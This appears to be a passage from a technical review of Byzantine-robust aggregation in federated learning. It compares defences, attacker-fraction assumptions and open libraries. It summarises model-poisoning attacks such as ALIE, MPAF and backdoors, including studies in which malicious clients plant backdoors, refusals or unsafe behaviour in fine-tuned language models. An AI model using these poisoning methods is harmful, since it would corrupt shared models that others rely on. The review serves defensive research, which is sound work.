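Bucketing also did badly with fewer attackers. On CIFAR-10, with only 2 of 17 clients running ALIE and a mildly uneven data split (α = 10), bucketing with the median stayed at 10% accuracy, and bucketing with the geometric median barely reached 30%. The server apparently formed only five or six groups, so two attackers could corrupt a third or more of them.

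The theory behind mixing doesn't predict gains this large. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the proven limit after mixing is

(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

With 4 of 17 clients Byzantine, the limit is about 2.5(κ + 1), which is always larger than κ. It is smaller than κ only when fewer than one in nine clients is Byzantine. The researchers suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gains better than their worst-case one.

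### Clipping the longest updates

Mixing is not enough when the data are extremely uneven. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, add a step before it called adaptive robust clipping. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the longest

k = ⌊2f(n − f)/n⌋

of them to the length of the next longest. With one Byzantine client among 17, k is 1, so the server shortens a single update.

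That small step had a large effect on CIFAR-10. The table shows worst-case accuracy over five attacks when 1 of 17 clients (6%) is Byzantine, again taking the highest accuracy from each run. All the rules already include nearest-neighbour mixing.

| Rule, with mixing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, clipped | α = 0.075 | α = 0.075, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
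| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Without attackers, the plain mean reached 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075.

Mixing probably failed because, with f = 1, each average leaves out only the most distant of the 17 updates. When honest clients differ greatly, that update may come from another honest client, so the attacker's long vector stays in the average. Clipping limits how much that vector can contribute. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with clipping, the output is never longer than the longest honest update, which the usual robust rules don't guarantee.

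A fixed clipping length does not work as well. If all honest clients send the same vector of length 10 and the server clips everything to length 2, the result is wrong by 8 even though the honest clients agree. In tests on MNIST with 3 Byzantine clients out of 13, a fixed length of 2 protected against sign flipping but failed completely under label flipping.

Adaptive clipping helps most in difficult settings. On MNIST with α = 0.5, it made little difference with up to 3 attackers alongside 10 honest clients. With 7 attackers, it raised worst-case accuracy from below 40% to above 80%. The gain also depends on good starting weights. With the initial weights multiplied by five, accuracy ended near 10% with or without clipping.

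Mixing and adaptive clipping solve somewhat different problems, and a server can use both. The evidence for them comes from their designers, several of whom worked on both. But they tested each addition on four existing rules under the same attacks, which makes the gains easier to interpret than a comparison of one new rule with several old ones.

### When the plain mean is better

If attackers can change only the labels of their data, a server may do best without a robust aggregator. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied poisoned clients that have wrong labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. For example, a group of users might mark spam as legitimate mail to spoil a shared spam filter.

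The result depends on two distances. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and let A be the same distance for a poisoned client. If δ is the fraction of poisoned clients, the error that remains after long training with the mean is at most of order δ²A². For robust rules, the limit depends on ξ instead:

- trimmed mean: δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)²
- centered clipping: δξ²

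Wrong labels can move a gradient only so far, so A is bounded. When each honest client holds a single class, the honest gradients differ greatly, and ξ is about as large as A. The mean's limit is then of order δ²ξ², and Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this order if it can't tell which clients are poisoned. At δ = 0.4, the trimmed mean's limit is 25 times the mean's. These limits leave out constants, so they don't predict the exact gap in a real training run.

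When clients' data are similar, ξ is small while A stays large, and the mean loses its advantage. In the experiments, with one of ten clients poisoned, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for a simple linear classifier on IID MNIST. When each client held data from one class, the mean was the best rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed for the neural networks.

No rule could have matched attack-free training in that last setting. The poisoned client held all the examples of one class, so the other clients had no correctly labelled examples of it.

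Resisting the attack explains only part of the mean's advantage. In a further test with a Dirichlet split of MNIST, the mean was the best rule at α = 0.01 even when the poisoned client flipped no labels, because robust rules lose accuracy at that level of unevenness by ignoring honest clients. At α = 0.03, the mean was best as long as the client flipped no more than 80% of its labels.

Peng and colleagues compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centered clipping and two rules that filter out suspicious clients, but not with mixing or adaptive clipping. The FoundationFL tests suggest that this omission matters, because the mean may do better than an older rule by itself but worse than the same rule with an addition. On the four-digit split of MNIST, with 20% of clients flipping labels, the mean's error was 0.27, slightly lower than the trimmed mean's 0.31 and the median's 0.32. Adding synthetic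 updates reduced the errors of the trimmed mean and the median to 0.08 and 0.10, and adding GAS reduced them to 0.06 and 0.07.

### Two proposals from 2026

*LiBRA* changes how Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare clients. For each class, each client adjusts random images until its model strongly assigns them to that class. It then sends the model's average outputs for each class's images, which are only 100 numbers in a ten-class task. The server compares these outputs to select clients, then combines their updates as before.

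The new versions were meant to match the original rules with a much smaller comparison. The researchers tested each new version against its original on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two small convolutional networks and ResNet-9. They also tested the plain mean, the median and the trimmed mean. The attacks were two backdoors and two kinds of label change. The data were IID.

All three new versions kept the attacks' success rates low. Accuracy typically rose by 4.2 points for Krum and 3.6 for Multi-Krum, and fell by 0.2 for Bulyan. But the extra work took clients 78% to 217% as long as a normal round of local training. The tests did not include ALIE, IPM or Min-Max, or an attacker that sends false outputs with a harmful update. That last attack is an obvious test because clients calculate the outputs themselves.

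*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture most of the variation, groups nearby updates, and uses a few clients known to be honest to decide which group to trust. A small neural network then creates artificial points around that group so that honest updates just outside it can join. The server averages only the real updates in the group.

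The EnCAgg experiments used a small network on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a news recommender on MIND, a dataset of news articles and readers. The baselines were the plain mean, Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and two newer methods based on clustering, DPFLA and FLGuardian. The attacks were ALIE, Min-Max and one originally designed for news recommenders, plus an adaptive attack on EnCAgg. The published settings don't include how the data were split among clients.

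With up to 10% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 81.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack, compared with 80.4% for FLGuardian and 73.3% for Krum. With up to 60% malicious, EnCAgg reached 80.7%, while every other method reached about 20% or less.

The second result comes from a test that favors EnCAgg, because most of the other rules assume an honest majority and EnCAgg's server is given a list of some honest clients in advance. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, that list could include up to four of the eight honest ones. The server could average only those four clients' updates, and no attack could affect the result. The paper doesn't compare EnCAgg with this simple average, which would show how much the clustering adds.

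One test suggests that the network that creates artificial points adds very little to the method. On MIND with 10% of clients malicious, removing the network lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing the reduction to two numbers lowered it by about 0.7 points.

Neither paper used nearest-neighbour mixing, bucketing or adaptive clipping in its baselines. EnCAgg may well beat the plain trimmed mean, which reached only 36.2% under ALIE in the same CIFAR-10 test, but a trimmed mean with mixing and clipping would have been a much stronger baseline.

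## Do the results hold for larger models and real deployments?

Most of the comparisons so far used small networks, such as LeNet-5, with about 60,000 parameters, and ResNet-18, with about 11 million. By contrast, *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter language model that people trained together over the internet on their own graphics cards, with anyone free to join. The comparisons also usually gave attackers control of at least a fifth of the clients, and researchers disagree about whether a real attacker could control that many.

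### Why size could matter

The weakness that Bulyan was designed to fix may get worse as models grow. If the noise in each of d coordinates is about σ, an attacker can hide a change of about σ√d in a single coordinate. The Agora model has nearly 800 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, so this change could be 28 times as large for the same σ. The proof that Krum converges may also become harder to apply. Li and colleagues point out that it assumes the norm of the true gradient is larger than the noise in the honest updates multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

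The gradient and its noise both get longer as the model grows. If the gradient's coordinates have a typical size μ and the noise's have a typical size σ, their lengths in a model with d parameters are about μ√d and σ√d, so the ratio between them is μ/σ at any model size. The robustness coefficient of Bareilles and colleagues doesn't contain d either. Theory alone therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to attack. That depends on whether their gradients are noisier relative to their length, which only experiments can settle.

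Distances between updates are also more predictable in larger models, which helps attackers who want to stay just within a limit. With independent normal noise, the squared distance between two honest updates typically varies by √(2/d) of its average, where d is the number of model parameters. This is about 0.6% for LeNet-5 and 0.04% for ResNet-18, so attackers have most of this advantage even with small models.

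For rules that compare every pair of updates, such as Krum, the number of clients is a bigger obstacle than the size of the model, because computation grows with n²d, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. Comparing updates from 20 clients training a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes about 1.6 trillion subtractions per round, which is little compared with the computation needed to train such a model. With 5,000 clients and the much smaller ResNet-18, it takes about 140 trillion.

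Memory may be a more serious problem for large models. The server can compute a mean by adding each update to a running total and then deleting the update, but to compute a median it needs every client's value for a coordinate at the same time. Twenty updates of 8.6 billion numbers take up 344 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The server can work through them in blocks, but it has to store them all first.

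### Byzantine tests on language models

Researchers have only recently begun to test robust aggregators on language models, and most of these tests avoid full-length updates. Clients usually fine-tune an existing model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave each original weight matrix as it is and train a correction

ΔW = (α/q) · B · A

where B and A are thin matrices of rank q and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and q = 8, a client trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A server that fine-tunes a model with eight billion parameters may therefore receive updates about as long as ResNet-18's.

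LoRA creates a new difficulty for distance-based rules, because different pairs of matrices can give the same correction. For example, (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same correction, but as lists of numbers they are far apart and their average is zero. Honest clients are unlikely to end up with opposite pairs, because they all start each round from the same B and A, but smaller mismatches of this kind could still make their updates look more different than they are.

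Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, propose a neural network that compares groups of LoRA updates and gives less weight to those that don't fit. They fine-tuned two openly available language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, to sort news articles and questions by topic. Compared with existing defences, their method improved accuracy by 1.21% and lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the correct text, by 13.34%. The accuracy gain may be small because sorting texts by topic is too easy for a pretrained model, much as recognising digits was for the image networks.

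They also write that nobody had specifically addressed Byzantine resilience in federated language models. This is a little too strong, since at least two earlier papers had tested Multi-Krum in this setting, though against attackers with narrower aims. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), two malicious clients out of ten trained a model to refuse requests about a chosen subject, and Multi-Krum did not stop them.

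The other paper, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), covers attackers who try to make a model less safe. Ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with LoRA for 100 rounds. Multi-Krum protected the model better with one pair of datasets, scoring 60 to 62 on a rule-based safety test while the trimmed mean scored about 52. The trimmed mean did slightly better with another pair, scoring 48 to 49 to Multi-Krum's 46. The server drew only three clients per round, and with n = 3 the original Krum's condition, 2f + 2 < n, allows no Byzantine clients.

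Another way to shorten updates is to have clients measure how the model's error changes along a few random directions and send only those measurements. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) combines this method with the trimmed mean to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. The clients' data were non-IID, and the attacks included IPM and sign flipping. The worst attack lowered accuracy by about one point when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, but by 7 to 8 points when it was sorting questions by type or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 16 clients, increasing the number of attackers from two to four made almost no difference, but six did noticeable harm.

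Tests in which clients send full-length updates use smaller models. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short children's stories, and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They ran each test with five random seeds, under four attacks for the language model and five for CIFAR-10. They studied what the server does after aggregation. With Muon, it rescales the combined momentum for each weight matrix to have equal strength in all directions, so a huge aggregate can't produce a huge step. Muon resisted the attacks better than ordinary gradient steps did. But their detailed comparison of aggregation rules, including bucketing and mixing, used only ResNet-18.

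*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) includes an experiment that fine-tunes BERT, an older language model, under an adaptive attack called HiDRA. HiDRA targets rules designed to limit the attackers' influence even when each update contains a very large number of values.

No study yet seems to have run the standard rules against the standard untargeted attacks on a model with billions of parameters and full-length updates. No one appears to have repeated a comparison like Zhang and colleagues', which covered 2,040 settings, on language models either. The rankings from small image networks are therefore untested at that size. They might hold for LoRA, where the updates are similar in length to those already tested, but the few results so far come from different tasks and attacks and don't provide a ranking.

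### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that the usual tests have little to do with real systems. Two of the four worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard. They considered eight combinations of what an attacker can do and know, and kept two as realistic:

- **Data poisoning:** the attacker puts false data on devices before training starts but can't see the model or alter the training software. They estimated that such an attacker could reach up to 0.1% of clients.
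- **Model poisoning:** the attacker breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and sends any update. This is much harder, so they put the limit at 0.01%.

The tests they criticised had 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. In an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. At their estimate of about $25 per device, buying that many would cost over $6 billion, while buying enough for 0.01% of installations would cost $2.5 million. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hacked devices, but would have to hide it from security software and keep up with changes to the app.

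They tested these fractions in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server drew 25 to 50 per round. With the plain mean, the accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(A later passage in the same paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses their order.)

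Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the plain mean is highly robust in practice, because most rounds include no compromised client. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a round with 50 clients has a 0.5% chance of including one. But in such a round, the attacker can multiply the compromised client's update by something like 10²⁰ and destroy the model. The published score would not show this collapse, because it is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training.

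Sampling many clients per round also weakens the argument. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production servers that use up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, 39% of those rounds would include at least one of them, so attackers would soon ruin the model if the operator relied on the mean alone.

Their case for a simple defence is much stronger. With norm clipping at length τ, one client among 5,000 can change the mean by at most 2τ/5,000. In their tests with 1% of clients compromised, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all lost less than one point in most settings. In a longer, 5,000-round test with 0.1% compromised, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points. With 10% compromised on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean did worse than norm clipping.

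They also found an easy defence against data poisoning, which is to limit how much data one client may use. Their strongest attackers gave each compromised client 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had 20 to 50 on average. The limit made these attacks nearly harmless, even with the plain mean.

### What if the clients are fake?

All these estimates assume that the attacker has to take over real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues state this assumption and argue that a company unable to keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning.

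Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that fake clients are cheap, because one computer can imitate many phones with free software. Their fake clients have no data and know only the models that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random weights, and in every round each fake client sends

λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current model and λ is a large number, one million by default. This always pulls the model towards the same useless point, so the effects add up over many rounds.

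With 1,000 genuine clients, adding 10 fake ones reduced accuracy under the plain mean to the level of random guessing. With 100 fake clients, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell 32 points on Purchase, although the server was given the exact number of values to trim. Random noise and an attack that reversed the model's last change lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by at most 4 points.

The trimmed mean fails here even though it removes every fake value. If the fake values are all at the low end of a coordinate, the server drops those 100 values and the 100 highest honest ones. If the honest values are normally distributed, the average of the remaining values is about 0.2σ too low. The next round shifts the model in the same direction again.

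Sampling fewer clients per round made little difference, because the share of fake clients in the sample stays the same on average. Norm clipping helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean combined with the best clipping length reached 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without clipping or attackers. Shorter clipping lengths blocked more of the attack but also slowed honest training.

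*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) suggests that the two sides describe different systems. In well-protected apps such as Google's keyboard, less than 1% of phones are compromised. A service built on a social network might have more than 10% fake accounts. Devices such as security cameras and routers fall in between. An attacker could buy access to a few hacked devices and use their data to make many fake clients more convincing.

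This seems right, and it means the dispute is mostly about identity checks. An operator who can verify that each client is a separate, genuine device has good reason to trust norm clipping. Without such checks, the large fractions of corrupted clients in the benchmarks are realistic, and honest clients may not even be a majority.

### A test with 342,477 users

Khan and colleagues tested the plain mean on a dataset from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the dataset's 342,477 users was a client. The server trained a small recurrent language model for 1,500 rounds, drawing 50 clients per round. The attackers used Stat-Opt.

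With 20% of clients malicious, the attack did serious damage, but that would take about 68,000 users. Below 5%, it had no effect on the mean. (Another sentence in the paper puts this limit at 2%.)

At 5% attackers, the mean probably survived because the attack was too weak. Shejwalkar and colleagues' explanation, that attackers are absent, does not apply here, because an average round still includes 2.5 attackers and 92% of rounds include at least one. Attackers have no reason to limit the length of their updates when the server uses the mean, and Cao and Gong's fake clients defeated it at 1% by sending enormous updates.

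Khan and colleagues' server used Adam, which may also have limited the damage. Adam divides each coordinate of the update by its recent typical size, so a very long update doesn't produce an equally long step. Their result is good evidence that Stat-Opt needs many malicious clients to harm this system, but it doesn't show that the mean is safe against every attack by 5% of clients.

The test also rules out defences that depend on a client's history. The server made 75,000 selections over 1,500 rounds, so at least 78% of the users never took part. FLDetector, which compares each client's update with that client's earlier ones, would have had no updates to compare for most users.

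### When attackers dominate the sample

Random selection can defeat a robust aggregator even when most clients are honest. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round. The chance of drawing exactly k malicious clients is

C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the cases from k = 5 to k = 10 gives about 2.5%. In a run of 200 rounds, attackers would make up at least half the sample about five times, and the chance of avoiding this completely is only 0.6%.

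| Clients drawn | Malicious | Chance that at least half are malicious | Expected rounds in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 20% | 2.5% | 5.1 |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 0.07% | 0.13 |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 18% | 37 |
| 50 of a very large number | 20% | 0.0002% | 0.0004 |

The third row is the setting in *Safe-FedLLM*, where about 18 of the 100 rounds would have had a malicious majority. No aggregation rule could have fixed those rounds.

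A more frequent problem is a wrong value of f, the number of attackers the server assumes are in each round. This would be a problem in Dao and colleagues' setting, where rounds include two attackers on average. If the server sets f = 2, about 64 of 200 rounds will include more than two. Setting f = 4 would be high enough for all but 2.5% of rounds, but would make the trimmed mean identical to the median.

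Many benchmarks avoid these problems by using every client in every round, as Li and colleagues did. This makes rules easier to compare, because an unlucky draw can't cause a bad result, but the results then apply most directly to small groups in which everyone takes part. Drawing more clients per round largely solves the majority problem, as the last row shows, but rules that compare every pair of updates then need much more computation.

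### Ideal and practical conditions in TFLlib

Chen and colleagues built TFLlib to find out how much unrealistic test conditions exaggerate the damage from attacks. Its scores measure the average damage and how much it varies. They used 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server drew 10 clients per round. The six datasets cover images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), tables (Purchase and Texas, a set of hospital records) and text (film reviews and news articles). Malicious clients could share information with each other but couldn't see honest clients' updates.

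Under the ideal settings, the data were IID (except in FEMNIST), all clients were equally fast, and every upload arrived. Under the practical settings, the data followed a mild Dirichlet split (α = 0.9), slower clients trained less, and some uploads failed.

The published results cover only backdoors, although TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks. Under ideal settings, several backdoors succeeded almost every time. Under practical settings, their success depended much more on the dataset:

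- On Texas, one attack, EdgeCase, still worked consistently, while three others had far lower success rates.
- On Purchase, a distributed backdoor worked well at one fraction of malicious clients, but the model's general accuracy collapsed at that same fraction, so an operator would probably notice.
- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often.

More attackers didn't always make an attack more successful. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between results in the ideal and practical settings partly to random participation. But by their definitions, the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of random participation.

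They also give an example that overstates how well random selection defends against attacks. They calculate that if the server draws 10% of clients each round, an attack lasting five rounds in a row has a 0.001% chance. But that is the chance of drawing one particular client five times in a row. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

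TFLlib's tests use FedAvg with the plain mean and no defence, so they measure the risk to an unprotected system and can't rank robust aggregators. The finding that uneven data weaken backdoors may not apply to untargeted attacks, which uneven data usually made more damaging in the earlier comparisons.

### Banks and hospitals

The usual benchmark, with 20 to 100 clients that all take part, looks more like a cross-silo system, in which institutions such as banks or hospitals train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there, because these clients have contracts and professional security, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems throughout training. They also report that untargeted data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even when the aggregation rule was the plain mean.

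Several benchmarks make 5 of 20 clients Byzantine. In a group of 20 hospitals, that would mean five had been hacked or were working together. A software fault at one hospital seems much more likely, so results with a single Byzantine client are probably the most useful for such a group. In Li and colleagues' tests, even one client sending weak IPM updates lowered Krum's accuracy by about 10 points.

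Attackers might also reach the model through an institution's own users. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied honest organisations that fine-tune a language model on text from the public, some of which contains a backdoor. With ten clients, 10% of each client's data poisoned and no defence, the backdoor worked 91% to nearly 100% of the time. It began to appear when about 2% of the data were poisoned.

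Robust aggregators offer little help when every organisation has some poisoned data. They work by finding a minority of unusual clients, but in this case all the updates are altered in a similar way and none stands out. An honest majority of clients then gives no protection, so each organisation has to check its own data.

Open projects like Agora fit neither category, because each participant contributes a lot of computing power, as an institution would, but has no contract and may be anonymous. So the arguments based on contracts and on enormous numbers of clients don't apply to them.

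### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues list the aggregation methods and security features of 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and 11 have no listed protection against malicious clients. IBM FL offers Krum, Flower offers Krum and Bulyan, and Alibaba's FedScope offers both and some others. The list doesn't show how many operators turn these features on. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the plain mean was the only rule used in practice, and Mozaffari and colleagues repeated this in 2024.

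Krum and Bulyan seem poorly suited to systems with many phones because they can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attackers, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy for Krum and 81.1% for Bulyan, compared with 86.6% for the plain mean, norm clipping and the trimmed mean.

Privacy features can also rule out a robust aggregator. Seven of the 14 platforms list secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. The server can still compute a mean, but without further cryptography it can't compare updates, sort their values or check their lengths. IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and Krum, but an operator would normally have to choose one. Phones could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a compromised phone could skip that step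 unless it had to prove its update was short enough.

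## Which open libraries can run these tests, and how would a fair test be set up?

Several open-source libraries include the common aggregation rules and attacks, so researchers testing a new rule don't have to reimplement them. Early systems such as AggregaThor (2019) and Garfield (2021) added robust aggregators to training on clusters of machines. The newer libraries simulate federated clients with uneven data and offer a choice of attacks.

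### What each library contains

Blades and ByzFL (González and colleagues) are mainly for comparing robust aggregators. FLPoison (Zhang and colleagues) also covers backdoors, and TFLlib (Chen and colleagues) focuses on attacks under realistic conditions. FedSecurity is the security component of FedML, which, like Flower, is a general library for federated learning.

| Library | Robust rules | Attacks | Data splits | Training |
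|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByzFL | at least ten, plus four kinds of pre-aggregation | sign and label flipping, ALIE, IPM, and tuned versions of the last two | IID, Dirichlet, gamma similarity | FedSGD, FedAvg |
| Blades | nine, including DnC and ClippedClustering | noise, sign and label flipping, ALIE, IPM, one from the Min-Max family | Dirichlet, sharding | FedSGD, FedAvg |
| FLPoison | 17 defences | eight untargeted, seven targeted | IID, Dirichlet | FedSGD, FedAvg, FedOpt |
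| TFLlib | none in the published tests | ten untargeted, six backdoors | IID, Dirichlet, with slow devices and failed uploads | FedAvg |
| FedSecurity | 14 defences, including Krum, Bulyan and centered clipping | zeroed, random or reversed updates, label flipping, backdoors, theft of private data | from FedML | from FedML |
| Flower | Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean | written by the user | chosen by the user | FedAvg, FedProx and others |

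(Sharding cuts the dataset into pieces and gives each client a few of them.)

The libraries also differ in how a user describes an experiment and in how recent they are:

| Library | How to specify an experiment | Version or age |
|---|---|---|
| ByzFL | one JSON settings file | version 0.0.11, from 2025 or later |
| Blades | one YAML settings file | built for PyTorch 2.0 and Ray 2.8, both from 2023 |
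| FLPoison | a folder of settings for each attack and defence | code accompanies the 2025 paper |
| TFLlib | numbers for the unevenness of data, devices and connections | code accompanies the 2026 paper |
| FedSecurity | fields in FedML's settings | dates from 2023 |
| Flower | Python code | a general library, not tied to one paper |

Blades runs its experiments through Ray Tune, a program for running many training jobs on one machine or a cluster, according to its *Overview*. Much of Blades' code is in a separate package, fedlib, whose GitHub page had four stars and one watcher, so users probably can't count on much outside help.

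Chen and colleagues count nine untargeted attacks in TFLlib but name ten. One of the ten, SignGuard, is the name of a defence in Blades and FLPoison. Their survey of platforms also lists FedML as having no protection against malicious clients, although FedSecurity contains 14 defences.

Flower requires the most work from the user. In a forum post, its developers asked for ideas on adding standard attacks and tests of defences, so at that point users still had to write their own malicious clients. By default, Flower's trimmed-mean strategy, *FedTrimmedAvg*, can train with as few as two clients, which is too few for a server to tell which update is malicious.

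### One ByzFL experiment from start to finish

González and colleagues' sample settings file describes a small experiment on MNIST. Ten honest clients train a small convolutional network with FedAvg for 800 rounds. In each round, 60% of the clients take part and each takes five local steps. The clients use momentum of 0.9, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves after rounds 200 and 400.

Some entries in the file are lists, and ByzFL runs every combination of their values:

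- 1, 2, 3 or 4 Byzantine clients
- gamma similarity of 1, 0.66 or 0.33
- the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean
- sign flipping or ALIE
- three random seeds

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 training runs. Gamma is the share of the data that the program assigns to clients at random; the program sorts the rest by class before dividing it among them. At a gamma of 0.33, about 70% of each client's images would show the same digit.

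The user starts all 144 runs with one command and sets how many run at once. ByzFL tests the model every 50 rounds and saves the results. A second command draws a heatmap for each rule, with the number of Byzantine clients on one axis and gamma on the other. Each heatmap has 12 cells, and each cell summarises six runs, from two attacks and three seeds. The cell shows the worst-case score, so if the median's best accuracy was 88% under sign flipping and 81% under ALIE, it would show 81%.

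The number of honest clients stays at ten while the number of attackers rises from one to four, so the corrupted fraction rises from 1/11 (9%) to 4/14 (29%). This is a good design because the honest clients always have the same data. In a test with a fixed total of 20 clients, going from one to eight attackers also removes seven honest clients, and part of the lost accuracy may come from their missing data.

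The sample file only illustrates the format and would make a weak test if copied for a real comparison. It has no run without attackers. It also clips every update to a fixed length of 2, which failed under label flipping in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024). The file includes sign flipping but not label flipping, so the heatmap would not show that failure.

### Can users extend Blades?

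Blades' documentation shows that users can extend the library, at least with new attacks, although González and colleagues say that it "is not designed to be extended or built upon". The *Customize Attack* tutorial defines a new label-flipping attack in fewer than ten lines of Python, then uses it in a FedAvg experiment on Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. The installation instructions also explain how to install Blades so that changes to its code take effect immediately.

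ByzFL's paper also presents the ability to apply rules to plain vectors, without training a model, as an advantage. Blades can do this too. Its *Comparing Built-in Aggregation Schemes* draws 100 points, 60 of them honest, from two normal distributions and applies the built-in rules directly to them.

ByzFL is easier to use than Blades for a standard comparison, because the user can set up the whole experiment in the settings file. The Blades tutorial requires the user to write four new classes and know something about how the library calls them. ByzFL is therefore probably the better starting point for someone who wants to add a rule and run it against many attacks.

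### Do two libraries give the same result?

Two libraries can produce opposite results for the same rule with their default settings. For centered clipping, fedlib uses a radius of 5 and 5 passes, while *Implement CenteredClip in averager*, a proposed addition to another library on GitHub, uses a radius of 1 and 20 passes.

Suppose again that 15 honest clients send 1 and five Byzantine clients send −100. Whether the server starts from 0 or from 1, fedlib's defaults give about −0.67 and the other library's give about 0.67, so the model would get worse with fedlib and better with the other library. If the honest clients sent 10 and the server started from 0, fedlib would give 8.3 and the other library 9.6, and the choice of library would matter much less.

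The fedlib code also keeps the last result as the starting point for the next round. If an experimenter used the same object for two training runs, the second run would therefore start from the last result of the first.

Attacks with the same name differ as well:

- **ALIE:** in ByzFL, the attackers shift the mean of the honest updates. FedSecurity's *backdoor_attack.py* treats ALIE as a backdoor attack, calculates the mean and spread from the corrupted clients, and leaves out the step that trains the backdoor.
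- **Label flipping:** Blades changes digit 0 to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. FLTest, a testing tool from SEED-VT, adds one to each label by default, so 0 becomes 1. The two versions agree only on what happens to 4 and 9.

Libraries also differ in how they handle settings that a rule doesn't allow. FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py* stops with an error if a round has fewer than 4f + 3 clients. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests seem to have broken this condition but still gave an accuracy for Bulyan. An error is more useful, because readers may take the accuracy as evidence against Bulyan.

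Even the median can differ between implementations. With an even number of clients, fedlib averages the two middle values, while PyTorch's median function returns the lower one. For the values 1, 2, 4 and 9, fedlib gives 3 and PyTorch gives 2.

One way to find such differences with little computation is to give both libraries the same vectors and compare the outputs before training anything. One of the vectors should contain "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0. *Attacks*, the documentation of Krum, a small library named after the rule, lists sending NaN as an attack, and a faulty client could easily do it by accident. PyTorch's median returns NaN if any input is NaN, and fedlib's median relies on that function. Unless other code removes such updates first, a single client could therefore ruin the result of fedlib's median, a rule that should tolerate almost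 half of the clients being faulty or malicious.

FLTest offers a more thorough check. According to SEED-VT, a user can describe a test once and run it in a reference implementation, in Flower and in NVFlare, a third general library. If the accuracies differ by more than chance would explain, the code or the default settings are the likely cause.

### Which rules should a new one have to beat?

Suppose a researcher has invented a new rule. A reasonable test would include eight candidates:

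1. the plain mean
2. the trimmed mean
3. Multi-Krum
4. DnC
5. the trimmed mean after adaptive clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing
6. Multi-Krum after the same two steps
7. the new rule
8. the new rule after the same two steps

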